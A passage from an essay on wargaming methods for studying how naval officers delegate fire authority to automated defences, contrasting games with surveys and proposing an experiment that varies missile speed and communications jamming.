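AI players could run hundreds of such variations in hours, but a thousand games with one model would repeat that model's biases in a way that a thousand games with different officers would not. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic games, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened beforehand. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models produce data about models, not about human decisions.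 They would rather use AI to look for inconsistencies in a scenario before people play it. That would suit a game about delegation, since an ambiguous firing option can spoil the results of every team that picks it.

### What a survey would have missed

The case for wargames is that they show how people reach a decision and turn up answers nobody thought to ask about. Some of CSIS's players proposed slowing their own operations, and the Atlantic Council's players probably delegated decisions about targets simply by sending drones instead of submarines. A survey with the question "Would you let the machine fire?" would not have recorded either choice.

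According to Reddie and colleagues, survey respondents also face few consequences and often describe how they would like to behave. A respondent can easily agree that "a human should always decide." In a game, somebody can object that following this rule will sink the ship, and the player then has to defend it or give it up. Panda and Reddie consider the discussion after the game essential because players can explain what they were thinking.

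Players can also become very involved. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 US game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Its final message read, "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." The game shocked its participants and helped move US policy away from the belief that leaders could control a nuclear escalation, although it did not show how often such a war would go that way.

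This defence is convincing when games are used to find reasons and surprises, but much less so when they are used to estimate rates. Games and surveys work well together. Island Intercept, a game about cyberattacks in a crisis over Taiwan, lets players on the American and Chinese sides respond to each other, and its designers then use what they learn in a survey experiment. Researchers could similarly use a game to discover the conditions that officers attach to automatic fire, and then a survey to count how many officers want each one.

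### A test that somebody could run

A feasible experiment would give serving officers the same crisis at two attack speeds, with and without reliable communications. Each officer would play alone, as the captain of a destroyer with an armed uncrewed boat 40 kilometres ahead. The officer would learn from the briefing whether enemy missiles take 97 or 33 seconds to arrive from the horizon, and whether the enemy can jam the link to the boat.

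| Move | What happens | What the organiser records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quiet patrol | The captain's first orders for the ship and the boat |
| 2 | Intelligence expects an attack within hours | Any change in the orders, and the reason |
| 3 | Eight missiles and a friendly helicopter appear on a screen in real time. In the jamming versions, the link to the boat fails. | The setting in force, the shots that the captain approves or stops, and any change the captain wants but cannot send to the boat |
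| 4 | The enemy withdraws and the link returns | Whether the captain takes authority back |

Captains write their orders in their own words, including targets, distance and expiry time, instead of choosing from a menu that might suggest an answer. Two people who don't know which version a captain played then sort the orders by whether they put the captain in, on or out of the loop. Automatic fire could hit the helicopter, and slow approval could leave too little time to stop the missiles.

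The second move allows the cleanest comparison, because every captain then knows the danger and no decision has yet had bad consequences. Later, a captain whose ship has just shot down the helicopter has a reason to take authority back that the others lack. A test of reluctance also needs a comparison with officers who have made no earlier decisions, so some additional officers could start at the fourth move.

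Eighty officers would be enough for a start, with 20 in each of the four versions. If 20% of captains facing slow missiles and 50% of those facing fast ones put the ship's defences on automatic, an experiment of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. It would be just as likely to detect an equally large effect of jamming on the boat's orders. To find out whether speed and jamming reinforce each other, the organiser would need roughly four times as many officers for an effect of the same size. War colleges are an obvious place to recruit them.

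The script ensures that every captain faces the same attack. A live opponent would make the crisis more realistic and could report how they interpreted an automatic setting, but the attack would then vary from captain to captain.
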